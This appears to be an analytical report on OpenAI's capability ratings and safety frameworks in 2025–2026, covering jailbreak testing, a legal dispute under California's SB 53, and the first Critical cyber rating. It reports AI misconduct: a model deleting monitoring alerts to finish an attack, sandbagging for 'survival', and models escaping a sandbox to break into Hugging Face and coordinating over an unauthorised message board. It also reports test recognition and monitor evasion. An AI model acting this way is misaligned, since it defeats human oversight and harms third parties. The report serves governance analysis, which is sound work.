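In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold in cybersecurity, which concerns automating attacks or the discovery of flaws that attackers could use. On 5 February 2026, it applied that level to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests.

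| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, with 34 real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, with 15 simulated network attacks | Completing an attack from start to finish | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI considered passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and lacked the defenders and monitoring of a hardened target, and a model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex's results in outside tests were less impressive. Irregular, a security company, found that the older GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3-Codex in two of three groups of challenges, although Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software.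 GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High because it could not rule this out. It had better grounds for this assumption than with GPT-5, because the new model had passed a set of tests that every earlier model had failed at least in part.

The model also did things the testers had not planned for. In one simulated network, its attack set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the oversight, and after that the model kept trying similar methods without success.

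The safeguards resembled those for biology. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. Security professionals could keep using the more sensitive abilities by proving their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

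Paying ChatGPT users got the model at launch, but Fortune (2026) reported that, as a precaution, OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which lets other software call the model automatically and at scale.

Testers repeatedly defeated the safeguards before release. On difficult examples, the monitor caught 78 percent of dangerous prompts and 89 percent of dangerous responses, and about three-quarters of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in the monitor and found six, or about one every 230 hours. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, and it worked on 78 percent of requests when given up to 200 attempts at each.

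OpenAI concluded that the known jailbreaks were no reason to stop the release and that it would fix them. It argued that new ones would be hard to find, that monitoring could still catch anyone who used one, and that it could respond quickly when one became public. This argument is reasonable when applied to long hacking campaigns, the company's main concern, because they leave more time for detection. It is less convincing for attackers who need only one working exploit and can stop using the model once they have it.

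### Later models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI continued to treat its main models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. To test whether GPT-5.5 had moved beyond High to Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave it a large computing budget and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of these programs in their standard configurations.

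With GPT-5.5, it became harder to tell what the model could do in biology without its refusals. OpenAI had listed helpful-only training among its elicitation methods for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. For GPT-5.5, it listed scaffolding and prompting, and for at least one biology test it reported a second score that counted refusals as successes. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the external biology filters switched off, but the model refused so often in one set of tasks that the results were hard to interpret. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received a version with reduced refusals and found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability over the helpful-only GPT-5.

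GPT-5.5 came with stronger cyber safeguards, including new restrictions on searching for flaws at large scale. The UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final ones worked because OpenAI had made a mistake in the version it provided. OpenAI reported that the serious jailbreaks found by its own outside testers no longer worked.

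In May 2026, OpenAI also treated one of its faster "Instant" models as High in both categories for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Previously, it had treated only its strongest reasoning and coding models as High.

GPT-5.6 followed in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes all three as High in both categories and below Critical. Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

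Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but also interrupted some legitimate work. The biology results were less reassuring. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refused more than 90 percent by combining trained refusals with external filters.

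OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It said the US government had requested this after seeing the company's plans and the models' abilities. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The restriction held back general release more than the one on GPT-5.3-Codex had, and it came from the government rather than the Preparedness Framework.

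### What treating a model as High means

When OpenAI treats a model as High, it applies the safeguards for that level, whether or not it has found that the model crossed the threshold. The reasons it gave for treating models as High varied considerably.

| Model | Date | Treated as High in | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology | Small gains over models already close to the threshold |
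| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Biology | Preparation for more capable updates |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity | In cybersecurity, passed all three main tests, so High could not be ruled out |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Between February and April 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity | Continued the treatment of earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity | Continued the treatment, and tested for Critical in cybersecurity |
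| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity | A "meaningful step up" in cybersecurity, but below Critical |

There is a good case for this practice, because mistakenly rating a model High is likely to do far less harm than mistakenly rating it below High. Waiting for proof would also give a company a reason to dispute unwelcome test results just before a launch. Under the framework, staff should start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

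But the public learns only that OpenAI took the precaution, not how capable it thinks the model is. GPT-5, which was about as capable as o3 in biology, has the same biology rating as every later model in the table. Nobody outside the company can tell from the ratings alone whether any model can help a novice make a weapon, or when one first could. The published scores help, but most come from proxy tests. OpenAI could keep the precaution and also publish its estimate of how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold.

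It is also unclear which safeguards the company must apply when it treats a model as High as a precaution. The framework's requirements apply to models that "reach" High. A developer that merely treats a model as High could argue that it adopted its safeguards voluntarily and may leave others out. The dispute was about a safeguard that OpenAI had left out, although the company made a different argument in its defence in February 2026.

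### The disputed clause

For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the OpenAI framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by the company's own staff. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

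OpenAI had already responded in the model's system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in later versions of the framework.

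OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards fully in place. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. Its compliance therefore depended on whether the clause applied to the model.

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework next to long-range autonomy only in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

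OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot sustain a plan is less likely to escape or sabotage research. Zach Stein-Perlman had found the scope of the rule's wording unclear even before the dispute, when the framework came out in April 2025.

Two other parts of the framework count against OpenAI's reading. First, the framework lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments a developer can use to show that a misaligned model is safe. This suggests that the requirement covers every High cyber model, and that a developer can meet it by documenting the model's lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report. Second, the framework names a misalignment report as a response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any tracked category, so the cybersecurity clause would add little if it applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The critics' reading fits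 the text better, although OpenAI may be honestly describing what it meant to write.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act independently for long periods. The company admitted it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

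Some evidence in OpenAI's own system card supports that doubt. The US testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research found that the model was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to, and that it sometimes underperformed on questions for reasons that included "optimizing for survival".

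None of this shows that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI. Apollo's tasks were short, took place in a closed environment and did not test whether the model could hide what it had done. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people covertly. But OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, while assuming that it lacked long-range autonomy because there was no good evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the clause would have applied on either interpretation.

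The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is a strong point, since Stein-Perlman had raised the question ten months earlier and OpenAI could have amended the framework at any time. Instead, OpenAI announced its interpretation in the same document that reported the first rating the clause could apply to.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In April, OpenAI gave much the same answer about GPT-5.5, citing proxy tests and the model's difficulty pursuing goals during internal use. It also found that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, although nearly all the misbehaviour was minor.

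The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models had reportedly acted independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy", so OpenAI could no longer use its February defence. The incident does not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability five months earlier. As of 25 July, Nolan had reported no ruling or penalty.

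### How the law changed the force of a rating

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly criticism. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made frameworks binding on large developers. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan reported in February that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts.

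SB 53 does not appear to require a pre-mitigation rating. Johnston described it as letting a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed, provided the company does not violate the plan or lie about it. New York's RAISE Act also leaves the content of the plan to the developer. Under either law, a rating is binding only if the developer includes it in its plan, and the plan's wording determines what the developer must then do.

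This makes it riskier to break a clear promise, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. It could discourage companies from treating a model as High when the evidence is uncertain, because doing so adds duties that a prosecutor can check. The accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would have been much harder to make if the company had waited for definitive evidence before treating the model as High.

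The European Union's AI Act also requires the leading developers to adopt such a safety policy, under provisions that Nolan dates to August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice sets out what the policy should contain. The Code's second draft came closest to requiring a pre-mitigation rating, because it included a comparison of risk with and without safeguards.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

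OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety and security framework under the European code. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework, which differs from the newer one in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy, which may go beyond the law | Compliance with Californian and European rules |
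| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Residual risk must be within acceptable levels |
| Development at the top level | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | May continue if residual risk is within acceptable levels |

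For cybersecurity and biological weapons, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. The tiers describe what a model can do, so placing a model in one is in effect a pre-mitigation rating. OpenAI then decides whether to release the model based on the residual risk, which it judges from the likelihood and scale of harm and the strength of the safeguards. The document does not give a number for acceptable risk.

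OpenAI also wrote into the new framework its precautionary practice of treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

The tiers for other dangers are less developed. Those for loss of control, which cover a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive or evade monitoring, are mostly exploratory. OpenAI sets no detailed tiers for harmful manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, so a pre-mitigation rating would be of little use for that risk.

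The new framework covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal uses in which a model might get around the company's oversight. The clause in the February dispute addressed the same danger, but the new framework does not apply that clause's safeguard to tier 2 in cybersecurity.

Having two frameworks makes it harder to tell which of OpenAI's promises California can enforce. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's existing safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, after OpenAI published the new document, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary and not a legal requirement. If SB 53 requires a company to follow only the framework it names for complying with the law, OpenAI could break a promise in the older Preparedness Framework without violating that requirement.

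A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices, and that the ban on misleading statements might cover promises made in either. The question matters most for the Critical level, because the requirement to halt development at that level is in the Preparedness Framework.

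## The first Critical rating, August to December 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had never before invoked this level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified standards for that level. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but partly because its models had broken into another company in July.

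### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to target the company. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the models used a previously unknown exploit, and that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days.

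One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI has since deactivated (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes most of the attack to the research model. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security failure, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes models communicating without authorisation through a message board, which reappeared after a wipe.

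The incident shows that pre-mitigation testing can be dangerous. To learn what a model can do without safeguards, a developer has to run it without them, so the test environment alone must be able to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about the public products, but it doesn't make tests with reduced safeguards any safer.

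OpenAI was not monitoring the research model when it escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier and more accurate rating might have prevented this. But the framework mainly requires tests before deployment, so a research model that OpenAI never planned to release could go without a thorough assessment. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

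### The announcement of 7 August

Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. OpenAI had announced its earlier High ratings when it released the models, but this time outsiders learned of a possible rating while the company was still developing the model and could change its plans.

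OpenAI said it was tightening protection of Astra's weights, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training. It also said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

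In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI described several overlapping pauses, only some of which resulted from the possible Critical rating.

| Work that OpenAI paused | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | OpenAI reviewed each workload separately and resumed some under new controls |
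| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | The July incident | Smaller-scale work continued after two weeks, under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The 7 August announcement | A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI cited both developments | Apparently restarted on 28 August |
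| Some smaller experimental training runs | No separate reason given | Still on hold on 1 September |

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". This was presumably the run it had described two weeks earlier as its largest. OpenAI had held back large runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment.

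The two-week pause therefore came from the break-in. OpenAI attributed only one pause to the possible rating alone, a partial pause on work that did not meet the security requirements. Some of Astra's training and evaluation met them and went ahead. OpenAI also continued smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, and it moved safety and alignment research into the more secure environments first.

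News reports did not always separate the two causes. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the new measures part of a broader tightening of standards as models improved.

The slowdown was never a complete halt, but OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent. The Next Web reported that Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

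### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or plan new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its rating on automated tests and on expert-supervised attempts to break into real software.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. This benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that some of them were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

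OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These two are better evidence than the perfect score, because unpublished flaws could not have been in Astra's training data.

Other tests showed similar gains. The last two in this table came from Irregular, the outside security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

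| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, with four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: exploiting components like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

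The Sandbox Bench result is especially relevant to internal use. OpenAI said it did not rely on these components alone to contain a model and had further barriers around them. But Astra could break through almost half of the first barriers it faced, and all but one of the flaws in the test were zero-days.

For the expert-led tests, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. Astra could also search the web and run up to 64 subagents. The first target was a widely used, hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

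The second target was an operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had combined flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker would need some access to the computer first, so this is less serious on its own than a remote break-in, but it could be much more serious when combined with a browser attack. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the product names.

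Irregular's results were less decisive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a success rate of 63 percent on easy FrontierCyber challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

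Different test conditions could explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's findings. Irregular's tests ran without public internet access, whereas OpenAI allowed web searches and long runs with many subagents. A success under generous conditions still shows that the model has the ability, and an attacker with stolen weights might arrange similar conditions.

A better objection is that the threshold says "many", while OpenAI described complete attacks on only two targets, one hardened browser and one operating system. The company was extrapolating from unusually well-defended software and from Astra's success in finding flaws elsewhere. I think this was reasonable, particularly since OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce only parts of such attacks. A rating that was too high would also have led to more protection.

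### How well the safeguards worked

OpenAI designed the safeguards for two dangers: that people might use Astra to attack others, and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had requested. The second danger exists during development as well as after release.

To test for misuse, OpenAI gave its models a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The margins of error, about 3 points for Astra and 5 for Sol, are far too small to explain the difference. But other models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which was a useful precaution against Astra simply learning the test.

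The test covered only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers and other protections around it. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means about one attack in 12 succeeds. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10), compared with more than 99 percent against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers would block some that got past the refusals. Even so, the new refusals were not strong enough to be the only safeguard.

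OpenAI also tested the complete system. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which included how much of the model's hacking ability remained after the jailbreak. This is a better result than for GPT-5.5, for which the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. However, the tests are not directly comparable, and OpenAI chose the criteria for the later one.

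OpenAI based a test for unrequested actions on the July incident. It gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after these targets in 56 percent of the runs, while Astra never did. In another test, the models could find a message board apparently used by other AI agents. When GPT-5.6 Sol found the board, it carried out the unauthorised action described there 52 percent of the time. When Astra found the board, it tried to communicate with the other agents 27 percent of the time but never carried out the action.

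OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Six days after release, the company added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests did not show that the model would be reliable in other settings. On 28 September, the UK institute, or AISI, reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the real target depends on.

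Both results can be correct, because a model may misbehave in one situation but not in another. But OpenAI's test closely resembled an incident that its staff had just spent weeks trying to keep from recurring, so the institute's simulations are probably more informative about behaviour that OpenAI did not have in mind.

OpenAI also uses automated monitors that review the model's reasoning and actions and can interrupt its work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. The company also warned that the model could take a harmful action before a monitor intervened.

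The UK institute tested some of the abilities that evasion would require, and OpenAI included the results in Astra's system card. Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor that reads reasoning with nothing to examine. The institute estimated Astra's time horizon on these problems, the length at which it solves half of them, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

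The institute concluded that these abilities could enable Astra to evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra does so, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. It had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It also thought the mathematics result might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

### Release with restricted cyber access

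OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September but restricted its hacking abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could get help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but that safeguards blocked exploit creation. A small group of testers had access to the more advanced functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

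In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of proof-of-concept exploit tasks with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Much of the protection therefore depends on giving Daybreak Blue to the right people and keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI considered the threat of stolen trusted accounts. It also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it considered high-risk.

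The safeguards also inconvenienced legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop work unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long tasks. OpenAI accepted more of these interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run.

The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary that left out details that could help attackers, and it did not say how much remaining risk it would accept. Zach Stein-Perlman had objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the rules set no level of assurance for safeguards, and this was the first time the omission affected a Critical model. Without a published minimum, readers can tell that 91.5 percent is better than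 59 percent but not whether it is enough.

### Comparison with the framework

| April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until it has specified Critical standards | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, and continued the rest |
| Apply safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Added stronger isolation, encryption and monitoring, and required alignment tests before internal use |
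| Release only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Judged that they did, and restricted cyber access |
| Expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model | Promised on 18 August to revise it, and released Astra under the existing version |

OpenAI never announced the complete halt that the framework describes. Whether it should have depends partly on when Astra counted as Critical. The halt applies to models that reach the Critical threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. But over the previous year, OpenAI had treated models as High when it could not rule out that they were. Applying the same practice at Critical would have triggered a halt in August unless the Critical standards already existed.

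It also depends on what counts as a standard. On 18 August, OpenAI described stricter requirements for isolation, security testing and monitoring in its research environments. On 1 September, it said that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent people from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These statements are the closest OpenAI came to publishing a Critical standard, but it did not label either one as the standard required by the framework. It published the first before the large training run restarted, and the second four days after the restart but before the release.

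OpenAI could have satisfied the rule with a more detailed internal standard, because the framework requires the company to specify standards but not to publish them. It could also argue that pausing only unsafe work achieved the purpose of a halt, since stopping everything would have prevented it from making Astra safer. Version 2 contains no exception for safety work, which is a weakness in the rule.

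This defence is plausible, but it replaces a halt with security requirements that OpenAI writes and checks itself. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until the Critical standards existed. On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied as long as its internal requirements were good enough. Outsiders cannot decide between these readings without seeing the requirements and knowing when OpenAI adopted them. It is also unclear whether the rule covered the run for future versions of Astra that restarted on 28 August.

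### Objections and OpenAI's reasons

The Next Web noted that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in July, a few weeks before it invoked the Critical level and announced a rewrite of the framework. OpenAI had described the closure as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. Other employees could still carry out the tests, and OpenAI said it would involve outside organisations in the revision. But OpenAI no longer had the team it had created to rate its models, just as the ratings were becoming more important.

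In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticised OpenAI's report on the July attack for including almost none of the models' actual reasoning and nothing about how employees had made their decisions. A parallel report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, quoted the models directly. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI was treating a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one. He had argued since 2023 that a developer should pause before a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI learned that the threshold was close only after training a model that might already have crossed it.

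OpenAI said it was continuing mainly because defenders need capable models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and because other developers will soon have similar models. Pachocki told reporters there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for the same progress outside OpenAI. But chief executive Sam Altman called it "a good time to slow down", according to The Next Web.

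The argument about defenders is a good reason to give the model to verified security teams. It is a weaker reason for a general release, because OpenAI blocks most advanced security work for ordinary users. Those users benefit from Astra's other capabilities, and the justification for releasing it to them has to be that the safeguards work.

### GPT-6.2 and the promised revision

By November, a Critical rating was no longer unusual. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

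| Model | Date in 2026 | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | High | High |

The cheaper line of models went from High to Critical in eight weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High in self-improvement, a rating for which the framework's table requires only stronger security. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests behind each of these ratings and on internal use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and was in some cases better at evading monitors. This makes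 both low capability scores and good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

OpenAI was still using the levels from April 2025, and it appears not to have released a third version of the framework by early December. The closest document is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2's release, which describes protections during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures respond directly to the July incident. The post describes the company's practices but does not replace the framework, whose rule on halting development at Critical has not changed.
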